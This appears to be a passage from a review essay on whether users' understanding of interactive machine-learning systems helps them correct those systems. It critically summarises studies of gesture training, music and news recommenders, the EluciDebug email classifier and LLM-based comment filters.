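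Ten of the students reported that they had learned to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. Some realised, without being taught, that each category should have roughly the same number of examples. The cellist learned to vary the string, speed and bow position when a distinction was easy for the model, so that the model would work in all conditions. When a distinction was hard, she kept those things constant so that the model would be more likely to pick up the difference that mattered. Her technique of deliberately varying what is irrelevant is much like the one that Cakmak and Thomaz had to spell out for most of the people teaching a robot in their study.

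Playing also exposed faults that cross-validation missed. The cellist rated every version of each model, and in four of the six tasks with at least three versions, the versions with higher cross-validation accuracy tended to get lower ratings. In one early training set, all the examples of one bow position had the wrong label. The model could easily learn the wrong labels and score well on them, but it was useless when she played. In other tasks she had probably changed something else along with the stroke, such as the string, and the model had learned that instead. She found these problems by playing, fixed them, and eventually rated all four models 10 out of 10. When another model kept confusing two bouncing strokes, she discovered that she wasn't playing them distinctly enough, and improved her technique.

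There was no comparison group, and some of the evidence comes from what students wrote in graded coursework. People could also make the task easier for the model. Twelve students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because their first choice didn't work or because the model did something useful with another one. The studies did not test what people believed about how the algorithms worked. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, they are evidence that people acquired a good functional model, but they don't show whether people also acquired a structural one.

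### Learning when a translator fails

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, turned learning about a system into a game. Forty-five people saw machine translations of 16 spoken French passages and could play the original audio of each sentence. They could have any sentence replaced with a professional translation before a second AI system answered a question about the passage from the English text alone. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, reduced in proportion to the share of sentences replaced, and a wrong answer lost six points, so the best strategy was to replace a sentence only if its mistranslation would make the second system answer wrongly. Eleven of the passages contained such an error.

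Average scores rose during the game and moved closer to the best possible score. People with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent speakers did well from the start. Those with only basic French tended to replace more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, and fell further short of the best score. Losing six points is hard to learn from if you can't tell what was wrong with the translation.

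Participants mostly learned to spot surface signs of trouble, such as incomplete or unnatural English. They found it much harder to use the fact that the system translated passages about sport worse than those about science. Seeing the system's transcript of the French raised the average score of intermediate speakers from 30 to about 57. Highlighting likely errors led to the most correct answers overall (70%, against about 65% with no help) but also to the lowest average score, because people often replaced whatever was highlighted. Han and colleagues had only four to seven people in each combination of language level and type of help, so these comparisons are tentative. Participants may also have improved partly because they got used to the scoring.

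### How quickly and clearly people see the result

A musician with a guess about the model could make a gesture, hear the result at once, and try again with one thing changed. The musicians also needed their models to work, which gave them a reason to keep testing. In the translation game, each decision led to a definite gain or loss. At the office door, someone who saw red might walk away and never find out whether the prediction was wrong. Someone who went in had to judge for themselves how interruptible the manager was, and could not reasonably ask the manager to stop typing to see whether the colour changed.

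The studies also measured different things. Tullio and colleagues asked people how the system worked, while the other two studies looked at whether people could train a system or anticipate its failures. An office worker could learn to ignore the screen when the manager was out and still believe that the manager controlled it by hand. The studies of musicians and translation players therefore support the view that a functional model is often enough, at least when results are quick and clear, but they do not show that using a system corrects a wrong theory of how it works.

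Quick, clear results may not be enough either. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people received AI advice on 30 problems each. After each problem, they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. The rating stayed the same in 67.3% of cases, and was more likely to change when the result was further from what the person had expected. An unchanged rating does not prove that someone learned nothing, since their opinion may have changed too little to affect the rating. These people found out only whether the AI was right, whereas the cellist could vary one thing at a time until she found out why her model was wrong.

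## AuPair, a music recommender whose users were taught how it works

Unlike the studies of office workers and musicians, *Tell Me More?* examined both what users believed about a system and how they corrected it. Kulesza and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair, which 62 people adjusted to their own tastes over five days. About half of them were first taught how it chose songs.

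### How AuPair chose songs

A listener started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair played similar music from a library of more than 36,000 songs. The listener could rate a song on a five-point scale or say what was wrong with it, for example that it was too mellow. They could also give the station general guidelines, such as to prefer garage rock or never play anything from the 1980s. The ratings were instance feedback, and most of the other input was feature feedback.

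AuPair judged how similar two artists were from the words people use to describe their music, which came from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages. It weighted the words by tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a common measure in search engines. A word counts for more if it often describes the artist in question, and for less if it describes many other artists too. In one standard version,

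weight = uses of the word for this artist × ln(number of artists / number of artists the word describes).

Suppose there are 5,000 artists, of whom 1,000 are described as "oldies" and only ten as "Merseybeat", the name for the Liverpool pop of the early 1960s. Each use of "oldies" then adds 1.6 to its weight, and each use of "Merseybeat" adds 6.2. A listener who wants more bands like the early Beatles should ask for "Merseybeat", because "oldies" also fits Elvis Presley and hundreds of others. Someone who doesn't know about the weighting could easily choose "oldies", thinking that the system is more likely to recognise a common word.

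### The lesson and the test

The participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one had any background in computer science. The researchers randomly assigned 32 of them to a 15-minute tutorial on AuPair's controls. The other 30 had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, including tf-idf and how AuPair extracts features such as tempo from audio files. Everyone then used AuPair as they pleased, although the researchers asked for at least two hours of listening and three stations.

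At the start and again at the end, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many of the options they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. The soundness score adds up the six results:

soundness = sum of (correctness × confidence),

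where correctness is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The score runs from −24, for someone who is always wrong and completely confident, to +24, for someone who is always right and completely confident.

Suppose a participant gets four questions right, with confidence 4, 3, 4 and 2, and two wrong, with confidence 2 and 1. The score is 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 10. Other participants with four right answers could score anything from −4 to 14, depending on how confident they were in each answer.

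The questions suit the claim being studied because they test whether people know what their feedback will do. But the lesson was good preparation for these questions, because the researchers had planned it by going through the controls and explaining how AuPair responds to each, and each question was about one type of control.

### What people learned

The people who had the lesson scored higher on the first day (p = 0.004) and still did on the fifth (p < 0.001). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the lesson had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The results were nearly the same when answers were scored only as right or wrong, ignoring confidence. So 15 minutes of teaching improved people's understanding of a fairly complicated system, and they still remembered it on the fifth day.

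Using AuPair for five days did not significantly change either group's average score, much as the office workers had kept their theories through six weeks of use. But the untaught group became more confident that they understood how AuPair chose songs. They rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 7 on average at the start and 5.25 at the end. The taught group's average went from 5.6 to 5.3, so the two groups ended up about equally confident, although the untaught group understood much less.

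The lesson did not seem to discourage people. The two groups found AuPair equally demanding to use. The untaught group's complaints included "confusing" and "overwhelming", while the taught group was more likely to call it "simplistic". Confidence in using computers rose for 22 of the 30 people in the taught group and 16 of the 32 in the untaught group. Kulesza and colleagues report this as significant (p = 0.011), but they compared the taught group with an even split rather than with the untaught group. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06.

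### Whether understanding helped

Only the listener can judge whether a station suits them, so the researchers had no objective measure of how good the recommendations were. On the last day, they asked participants how satisfied they were with the playlists and whether the result had been worth the effort of adjusting AuPair.

| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, taught and untaught groups | no significant difference | 0.129 |
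| Soundness and satisfaction | R² = 0.02 | 0.272 |
| Improvement in soundness and perceived benefit | R² = 0.07 | 0.041 |
| Improvement in soundness and satisfaction | R² = 0.06 | 0.053 |
| Improvement and number of actions, taught group | r = 0.39 | 0.031 |
| Improvement and number of actions, untaught group | r = 0.01 | 0.952 |
| Improvement and time spent | r = −0.27 | 0.032 |

*r* ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.

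Because the lesson was randomly assigned, comparing the groups is the best test of cause and effect. The lesson clearly improved understanding but did not significantly change satisfaction. With about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, so the lesson may still have raised satisfaction modestly. Soundness scores didn't predict satisfaction either, and Kulesza and colleagues report that the scores had little bearing on perceived benefit.

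Perceived benefit was instead related to how much a person's score improved between the first day and the last. This is surprising if understanding gives people control. Someone who went from −10 to 0 would tend to find the effort more worthwhile than someone who scored 20 both times, even though the second person understood AuPair far better. Kulesza and colleagues examined improvement partly because some theories of learning emphasize changes in knowledge over its level.

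The effect is also small. Improvement accounts for 7% of the variation in perceived benefit, and its relationship with satisfaction just misses statistical significance. None of the results in the table would pass a standard correction for the number of tests the researchers ran. Six questions also give a noisy measure of improvement, since changing one answer from confidently wrong to confidently right adds eight points. The group averages hardly moved, so some people's gains must have roughly cancelled out other people's losses, and some of these changes were probably luck.

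Even if the relationship is real, adjusting AuPair may have taught people how it worked, rather than the other way round. Kulesza and colleagues reply that people who made more adjustments would then have improved more in both groups, but did so only in the taught group. However, with so few people, the correlations of 0.39 and 0.01 are not significantly different (p is about 0.13). And if the difference is real, the lesson may have helped people learn from their adjustments, in which case the adjustments still caused the improvement. Another possible explanation is that people who liked what they heard paid more attention.

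Kulesza and colleagues also doubt that people learned to control AuPair just by using it, because it never showed them its reasoning. But the musicians' software didn't show its reasoning either, and the musicians learned a lot from using it.

The number of actions is a poor measure of feedback quality, because the log also counted moving on to the next song and looking at a song's features. Participants who improved more spent less time with AuPair. Kulesza and colleagues suggest they were more efficient, but the time included listening, so they may just have listened less. Satisfaction also depended on the library, which had about 5,300 artists when the commercial service Pandora had more than 80,000. One participant called the system excellent but the selection poor.

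A better test would have been to have listeners rate songs AuPair chose before and after their feedback, without knowing which were which. This would have shown whether the feedback improved the station, and whether it improved more for people who had been taught how AuPair worked.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn how a recommender works, but weak evidence that this helps them control it. Its abstract is more positive, saying that the people who improved most were "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate to their satisfaction", although the p-value for satisfaction was 0.053. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the email sorter EluciDebug, states the result more strongly still. It cites the AuPair study as having found a linear correlation between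 the quality of a user's mental model and the user's ability to control the system. The 2012 tables instead show a correlation between *changes* in that quality and users' own opinion of whether their effort had been worthwhile.

### Readers who edited their news profiles

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) has the objective measure that the AuPair study lacks, and its results are less encouraging. It describes YourNews, which recommended articles by comparing them with keywords from what a person had already read. YourNews displayed these keywords, with the most important in larger type, and let readers remove them or add their own. The recommendations changed immediately after each edit.

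Ten graduate students used YourNews to collect articles for reports on school security and food contamination. Each student could edit the profile for one topic but could not see it for the other. Annotators judged which articles were relevant. In the second of two sessions, more than 90% of the top recommendations were relevant when students could not edit the profile, compared with about 71% of the top 20 when they could. Of the articles students chose for their reports, 87% were relevant without editing and 75% with it.

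Students who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. One student removed 15 keywords and added one, and only 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant. For two students who made no changes, the figures were 94% and 100%. Ahn and colleagues estimate that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one, but they base this on very few people. Here too, the cause could run the other way, because poor recommendations give people a reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence of harm, although only ten students took part and each used the two versions for different topics.

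An earlier study by Annika Waern found that editing tends to improve poor profiles and harm good ones. Readers in that study saw the effect of a change only after a delay, and Ahn and colleagues expected immediate results to solve the problem. They think immediate results didn't solve it because readers could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. The students were as confident in the editable version as in the other, and on average they rated their experience with it slightly higher. *NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007), a study of another news system with editable profiles, also concluded that people should use such editing with caution.

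YourNews often recommended several articles about the same news, so some students may have removed keywords to get rid of stories they already knew. The annotators judged only whether an article was relevant, so an edit that gave a student fewer repeats, as intended, could count as harm. The study shows that people's feedback can make a recommender worse by an objective measure, but it doesn't show that a wrong mental model was the reason, because nobody measured what the students thought an edit would do.

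### Control without much understanding

Newer recommenders can accept requests in ordinary language, so their users no longer need to know that "Merseybeat" carries more weight than "oldies". In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested one such recommender with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for requests. On average, they rated their control at 5.4 out of 7 with the box and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 with the box and 4.9 without it. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with the box and 14% without it, but this difference was not significant. Carroll and colleagues didn't teach participants how the recommender worked or test whether they understood it.

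People still have to know what to ask for when they use a request box. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) argues that controls don't help someone who can tell something is wrong with their recommendations but doesn't know what to change.

People can also understand a recommender without feeling in control of it. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people about the recommenders they use. Thirteen had worked out, by observation or guesswork, how these systems operate, and seven suspected that apps were eavesdropping on their conversations. Most knew that likes, blocks and searches could affect what they saw, but 12 still felt they had little control. They felt more in control when an action had an immediate, visible effect.

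In a 2021 experiment, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues compared people with and without a detailed view of their profile (*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, 2026). All 102 participants could vote political news articles up or down. Half could also see and adjust sliders for the political slant and amount of news on each of 11 topics. The people with sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but enjoyed the system less.

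The researchers compared the share of articles that people voted up at the beginning and end. Among people who had liked few articles at first, this share rose by 19 percentage points with sliders and 17 without. Among those who had liked the most, it fell by 9 points with sliders and 6 without. This resembles Waern's finding about good and bad profiles, but it also happened without sliders, so the sliders cannot be the main cause. People who start with an unusually high or low score often move towards the average anyway. In the middle group, people with sliders did 14 points better than those without. The p-value was 0.033, above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers used to allow for several tests.

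*SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing recommenders that users can steer, recommends letting users inspect a recommender so that they know how best to change it. Some researchers think that people acquire this knowledge through use. *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a field test of a recommender with many user settings, includes as evidence a participant's comment that letting it learn from their history had made the recommendations clearer. Such comments are weak evidence, because AuPair's untaught users also came to feel that they understood it, without scoring any better.

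### Whether an edit does what it appears to do

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page lists a person's inferred interests in plain words and lets them add or remove some. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe the system behind it in *CLEAR* and distinguish between a profile that people can read and one whose edits change what they see. To test whether people could read the profile, they asked 393 users to judge the interests it listed, and the users rated about 88.5% of them accurate. Users most often rejected an interest because they had watched videos on the subject without being interested in it.

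To test the second, Guo and colleagues measured what happened after people added interests. On average, Instagram showed a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the new interests. In a randomised experiment, removing the parts of the system that respond to such additions lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points, so the additions had an effect. But Instagram would have shown a matching video for many of the new interests anyway. So someone who adds "painting" and then sees a video about painting can't be sure that the edit caused it.

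People liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of the others, but they also skipped the matching videos more often and spent 10% less time on each. The comparison was not randomised, so the kind of video may explain some of the difference.

A profile that is easy to read and edit can also have almost no effect on which items rank highest. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, re-ran a published recommender that predicts ratings from a written description of a person's tastes. They replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one that listed crime and mystery as the favourite genre, then had the model score 330 films. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 for crime films and 0.059 for romances, but the difference between these increases was not significant. The share of crime films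 in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the model's training. The model learned to predict the ratings people gave to films they had already chosen to watch, and it used the profile mostly to estimate how generously a person rates films in general. A user who read this profile, found it accurate and rewrote it sensibly would still be wrong about what the change would do.

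## EluciDebug, an email sorter that explains itself and accepts corrections

Kulesza and colleagues designed EluciDebug so that people could edit its explanations with predictable results. It looks like an ordinary email program and predicts which folder each new message belongs in. It shows the evidence for each prediction, and the user can correct that evidence as well as move the message. The researchers call this explanatory debugging because the user is fixing faults in what the program has learned. According to Teso and colleagues, EluciDebug was the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning.

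In their example, an engineer called Alice wants her email sorted automatically. Messages from her colleague Bob should go to the sports folder if they mention hockey, to the project folder if they concern their shared project, and otherwise to a folder for Bob. Alice could teach the program this by filing his messages herself, but Bob may not send enough of them before the hockey season ends. When she files one of his hockey messages under sports, the program might also learn to associate that folder with Bob instead of hockey.

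### How the program weighs words

EluciDebug uses multinomial naive Bayes, a standard method for sorting text. For each folder, it multiplies the folder's share of all filed messages by the probability of each of the new message's words in that folder:

score = Pr(folder) × Pr(first word | folder) × Pr(second word | folder) × …

A word that occurs twice in the message counts twice. The program picks the folder with the highest score and calculates its confidence by dividing that score by the total for all folders. The method is "naive" because it treats words as unrelated, so "ice" and "hockey" count as separate pieces of evidence even though they usually appear together.

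The program estimates a word's probability in a folder from counts:

Pr(word | folder) = (*p* + *F*) / (sum of *p* for all words + sum of *F* for all words)

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's messages. The smoothing term *p*, usually 1, acts like an extra occurrence. Without it, a word that had never appeared in the folder would have a probability of zero, and any message containing that word would give the folder a score of zero, whatever else the message said.

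Suppose Alice has only two folders, sports and project, with four messages in each, and the program knows only four words. In the sports folder, "pool" (as in the office sports pool) occurs six times and the other words never occur. In the project folder, "budget" occurs five times and "Bob" once. With a smoothing term of 1 for every word, the denominator is 4 + 6 = 10 for both folders. "Bob" therefore has a probability of 0.1 in sports and 0.2 in project, while the new word "hockey" has a probability of 0.1 in each.

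Bob now writes about hockey. The folders are the same size, so only the words affect the prediction. The sports folder scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the project folder scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. This gives sports a 33% chance, so the message goes in the project folder.

Alice moves it to sports because it's about hockey. The program adds one occurrence of "hockey" to the sports counts, but also one of "Bob", and both words now have a probability of 2/12 there. Bob's next hockey message will go to sports, as Alice wants, but so will a message from Bob that contains no other word the program knows. The chance that such a message belongs in sports has risen from 33% to 51%, partly because sports now holds five of the nine messages. Based on the words alone, the chance would be 45%, and the message would have stayed in project.

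Alice could instead leave the message where it is and raise the smoothing term for "hockey" in the sports folder from 1 to 9. This adds eight imaginary occurrences of "hockey" and none of "Bob". In the sports folder, "hockey" then has a probability of 9/18 and "Bob" 1/18, so Bob's hockey messages go to the sports folder and his other messages stay in the project folder.

| | Chance of sports, "Bob" and "hockey" | Chance of sports, "Bob" only |
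|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 33% | 33% |
| After filing the message under sports | 63% | 51% |
| After raising "hockey" instead | 58% | 22% |

Even this correction affects other words. The probabilities of all the words in a folder must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "hockey" lowers the rest, and "pool" falls from 0.7 to 0.39. A message that contains only "pool" still goes to the sports folder, but with slightly less confidence.

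Labels alone would also resolve the confusion about Bob if Alice filed enough of his other messages under project. Until then, the program cannot determine which of the two words she had in mind.

### Sound and complete explanations

Kulesza and colleagues set out principles for both halves of explanatory debugging. The program's explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming the user. They based this largely on *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, an earlier study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations.

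Seventeen people each named five artists and then listened to up to eight recommended songs. For each person, the recommender found the 15 users with the most similar tastes among about 200,000 on the music site Last.fm, and picked 20 other artists those users played. To choose songs by those artists, it combined the predictions of 100 decision trees, each of which sorts songs using a series of questions about features such as tempo and loudness. Participants had paper sheets explaining the choices, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the recommender had picked it.

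The most sound version of the sheets showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound version showed a single tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound reduced them to one question about one feature. Less complete versions left out some of the sheets, such as an overview of the process, or listed fewer similar listeners.

Three of the four people with the best mental models received explanations that were both sound and complete. Most of the people who received a middling version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to work best as a compromise between detail and simplicity. Sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. People who received complete but oversimplified explanations thought them well worth the effort but trusted them least. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing on the sheets and never energy or anything else. Each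 version had only four or five participants, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

Every participant at some point thought the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although one of the sheets listed everything it used. They also talked far more about features than about how the recommender combined them, just as the office workers could name sensors without knowing how the door display used them. Participants who consulted the overview of the process were more likely to describe it correctly, but few looked at it often. Participants could not correct this recommender, so the study shows only what helps people understand a system. Those who understood it better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.

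EluciDebug therefore includes the overview in the explanation of every prediction. A cloud at the top shows the message's important words. Each word's colour shows which topic it supports, and its size shows how strongly. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the sizes of the folders, and a line at the bottom explains how the words and folder sizes together produce the program's confidence. To keep this manageable, EluciDebug starts with only the ten most informative words. In the designers' tests, lists of up to 50 words did no better.

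### Corrections that count

Kulesza and colleagues want people to give feedback in the explanation itself, so that they don't have to work out how to apply what they have read through a separate control. In EluciDebug, a panel shows every word in the model with a bar for each topic. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar up to make a word stronger evidence for that topic, which raises the word's smoothing term.

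Corrections should also be reversible, because people can make a model worse. EluciDebug lets users undo any number of changes to the words. The program should also show the effect of each correction, even a small one. Small arrows mark every rise or fall in the program's confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed. Users can therefore see the effects of editing a word immediately, which was hard for people adding interests on Instagram.

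The last principle is that the program must always honour feedback. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped correcting a device that seemed to ignore them. With naive Bayes, Alice's change would normally fade as she filed more messages, because the real counts would grow while the smoothing term stayed the same. EluciDebug prevents this by raising the term in proportion. If a word has nine imaginary occurrences and three real ones, and the real count later reaches 30, the imaginary count becomes 90. The drawback is that a mistaken correction also stays at full strength until the user notices and undoes it.

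These principles conflict, especially being complete and not overwhelming people. They are easier to satisfy with naive Bayes and a few dozen words than with a large neural network. In their 2022 survey, Teso and colleagues found no general method that satisfied all of them.

### The experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a black-box version that gave no explanations and accepted no feedback about words, so they could only label messages by filing them. Both groups had to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, all taken from old internet discussion groups. The program started with ten training messages, five on each sport, and 1,185 unsorted ones. After a short tutorial and some practice on other topics, participants had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions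 as accurate as they could.

| Average per participant | EluciDebug | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1, words in use during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mental model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

All these differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). People who used EluciDebug trained a better classifier with about a quarter of the labels. They made about 61 changes to the words, mostly additions, and removed most of the ten words the program had started with. Counting both labels and word changes, they took about 108 actions, compared with the other group's 182, and each action improved the classifier about twice as much.

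Measuring the gain per action counts dragging a bar the same as filing a message, although the black-box group clearly completed their actions faster. Both groups had half an hour, so the final F1 scores are a fair comparison of what people achieved in that time. EluciDebug's score is higher only when the black-box program uses very few words.

### What the labels could have done

During the session, the black-box program based its predictions on ten words, which it chose again after every label. EluciDebug's users could add as many words as they liked, and had about 36 on average by the end. Most text classifiers use nearly all the words in their training messages. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained everyone's classifier this way after the experiment, using the same labels, the black-box group's average F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.94, well above the 0.87 of EluciDebug's users. The black-box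 group's labels had contained far more information than their ten-word classifier could use.

On this task, people who did not know how the classifier worked and could only label messages trained the best classifier. This is a strong argument against providing explanations when users have plenty of messages to label and can label them quickly.

The retraining also used only the labels from EluciDebug's users and ignored their changes to the words. The retrained classifiers averaged 0.87, compared with 0.85 during the session. So the main benefit of choosing words in this experiment may have been to make up for a very short word list. Hand-picked words can also cause a classifier to overfit.

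Alice, however, has few messages from Bob and no time to wait for more. Word feedback can start a classifier off with no training messages, and EluciDebug's users improved theirs quickly within the first ten actions. The black-box group never did better after the same number of actions, even with all the words in use. Kulesza and colleagues infer that EluciDebug's users gave more useful labels. This is the study's most interesting evidence that understanding improves feedback, because the retrained classifiers did not benefit directly from the word changes. Another possible explanation is that people who can also correct words save their labels for the messages where a label helps most, whether or not they understand the classifier better.

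Three of EluciDebug's users labelled no messages, while everyone in the black-box group labelled at least 56. Kulesza and colleagues think the word controls discouraged people from labelling, and suggest that such a program should stress how useful labels can be. EluciDebug showed users how it weighed each word, but this did not help them decide whether to adjust a word or label another message next.

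### What people understood

To test participants' mental models, Kulesza and colleagues gave them three short training messages about swimming and tennis, then asked how the program would classify 12 other messages and why. They graded only the reasons, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, and did so without knowing which version each participant had used. The classification depended on an obvious word in four of the messages, on a word with no natural link to the topic in another four, and on the number of training messages about each topic in the last four. Each set of four was worth eight points.

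Both groups did well on the obvious words, with EluciDebug's users scoring 7.3 points and the others 6.7. Most of the overall difference came from the less obvious words, on which EluciDebug's users scored 6.8 and the others 2.8. EluciDebug's users had evidently learned that a word can count as evidence even if it has nothing to do with the topic. Knowing this helps when correcting a classifier, because labeling a message can strengthen any word in it.

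However, the test slightly favored EluciDebug's users, who had a sheet listing the important words, as the program's panel does, while the black-box group had no such sheet. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from being able to read an explanation rather than from having a better mental model.

Hardly anyone understood the role of folder size. On questions about it, EluciDebug's users averaged 1.8 points out of eight and the black-box group averaged 0.6, and most people in both groups got none right. Yet every explanation in EluciDebug had included a chart of the folder sizes. Perhaps people ignored the chart because folder size rarely mattered in their task. The two folders started out equal and would have stayed nearly equal for anyone who labelled similar numbers of hockey and baseball messages. Folder size did matter in Alice's mailbox, where a change in it finally sent Bob's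 other message to the wrong folder.

### Whether understanding made the difference

People with higher mental model scores tended to have more accurate classifiers (correlation 0.282, p = 0.013), and Kulesza and colleagues conclude that participants benefited from what they had learned about the program. But this correlation combines the two groups, and EluciDebug's users scored higher on both measures, possibly for unrelated reasons. Assuming the F1 scores are those of the classifiers people actually used, a rough estimate from the published test statistics is that these group differences would produce a correlation of about 0.33 even if understanding and accuracy were unrelated within each group. The observed correlation is slightly smaller, so it is not evidence that, among people using the same version, those who understood it better also trained it better.

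The comparison between the groups has a similar problem, because EluciDebug's users had both explanations and a richer way to give feedback. Someone who had never seen an explanation could still have guessed that "goalie" suggests hockey and "inning" suggests baseball, and might have done just as well if given a box to type those words in. To separate the two effects, the experiment needed two more groups, one that saw explanations but could only give labels as feedback, and one that could choose words but saw no explanations.

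EluciDebug's users also rated their version more helpful (4.8 out of 6, against 4.3) and did not report a heavier workload. The explanations may not be the only cause here either, because giving feedback can itself change people's opinion of a system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) describes a negative effect among people who gave more feedback to an object detector, and positive effects in earlier studies of more subjective tasks.

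### Changing the explanations or the editing

EluciDebug combined explanations with corrections, and two later experiments each varied one of the two. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers the same tools for improving a model that predicts diabetes and varied only the explanations. Participants could leave out variables, exclude some patients from the training data or have the program correct problems in the data automatically. One group saw explanations of the training data, including its quality and any suspicious values. Another saw which factors and rules the model relied on, and a third saw both.

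After 15 minutes, the people with both kinds of explanation had significantly more accurate email-sorting models than either of the other groups, and 16 of the 18 had improved on the original. So explanations can lead to better feedback even when the means of giving it stay the same. But the three groups did not differ significantly on a test of how well they understood the system (p = 0.67). If the fuller explanations helped, they did so without measurably improving people's mental models. They may have shown people what to fix, like the recipes that Cakmak and Thomaz gave to people teaching robots.

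The result is also less certain than it looks. Bhattacharya and colleagues excluded 22 people who had not finished the tasks or the questions, which left the group with both kinds of explanation as the smallest. That group also reported the heaviest workload, so those who finished may have been unusually able or determined. All participants could see the accuracy score while trying different settings and were told to keep the settings that scored highest, so some of the improvement may have been luck. The study also had no group without explanations.

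In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, all 43 participants saw a model's reasoning as a decision tree, but only some could change it. The tasks were to predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. To imitate a user who knows things the model doesn't, the researchers taught participants a rule based on one part of the data and trained the model on another part.

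With the tree in view, people who had edited it by hand predicted the model's decisions correctly 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 62% to 77% for those who could only read it. The editors had replaced much of the model's reasoning with rules they already knew, which made it easier to predict, and one said she knew the rule well because she had created it. Their higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily show that correcting a model teaches people how it works.

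Hand editing reduced the model's accuracy on data like its original training data to 59.8%, compared with 78.9% for the unedited model. On the kind of data the participants' own rule was based on, accuracy was 71.4% with hand editing and 49.5% without, although the overall difference between versions was not statistically significant. Whether the edits helped depends on whether the user's rule or the original data better matches the cases the model will be used on. A third version, which suggested improvements to people's rules, was more accurate than hand editing on both kinds of data, at 69.9% and 75.7%.

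Chen and colleagues also compared this assisted editing with labelling, using simulated labels for the heart disease task. Labelling took 148 examples to match editing. They estimate that labelling that many would take a person about 16 minutes, whereas editing took a little over three. As with EluciDebug, editing gets results sooner, but labelling catches up with enough examples.

Most people also seem able to correct explanations competently. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, 2025) reports two studies in which a total of 713 people corrected a model's explanations of its predictions. Their feedback was generally satisfactory, and the order in which they saw right and wrong explanations had only a small and inconsistent effect on its quality.

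### Telling a language model what you mean

People can now describe what they want in ordinary language instead of adjusting the words in a model. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of building filters for unwanted YouTube comments: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and writing instructions for GPT-4, a large language model. The 37 participants had no programming experience and were given 15 minutes with each method. The researchers scored each filter against 100 comments that its creator had labelled beforehand.

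Instructions worked best, catching many more of the unwanted comments and scoring an average F1 0.14 higher than labels and 0.11 higher than rules. Rules were no better than labels on F1, although people could see exactly which phrase had triggered each removal. Participants understood the rules' mistakes best, but a sound mental model is of limited use if people can't express what they want through the available feedback. They often couldn't fix the mistakes, because the same word might be offensive in one comment and harmless in another.

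Like Alice, one participant worried that labels could mislead the filter. If all the comments they removed happened to mention Texas, the filter might treat the mention of Texas as the reason for removing them. An instruction avoids this because it states the reason. But the filters that followed instructions reached 95% of their best F1 score within about five minutes, and after that people struggled to refine them. They had trouble explaining the difference between a mild insult and a serious one, and were puzzled when a filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Some pasted in an example of a comment they didn't want, but the filter still let it through.

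Newer language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Alice could tell one in a single sentence where to put Bob's hockey messages, without knowing about smoothing terms or folder sizes. She would still have to find out which messages it classifies as being about hockey, for instance whether it includes a note about the budget that mentions last night's game.

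## Choosing words for a sentiment classifier, where feedback did not help

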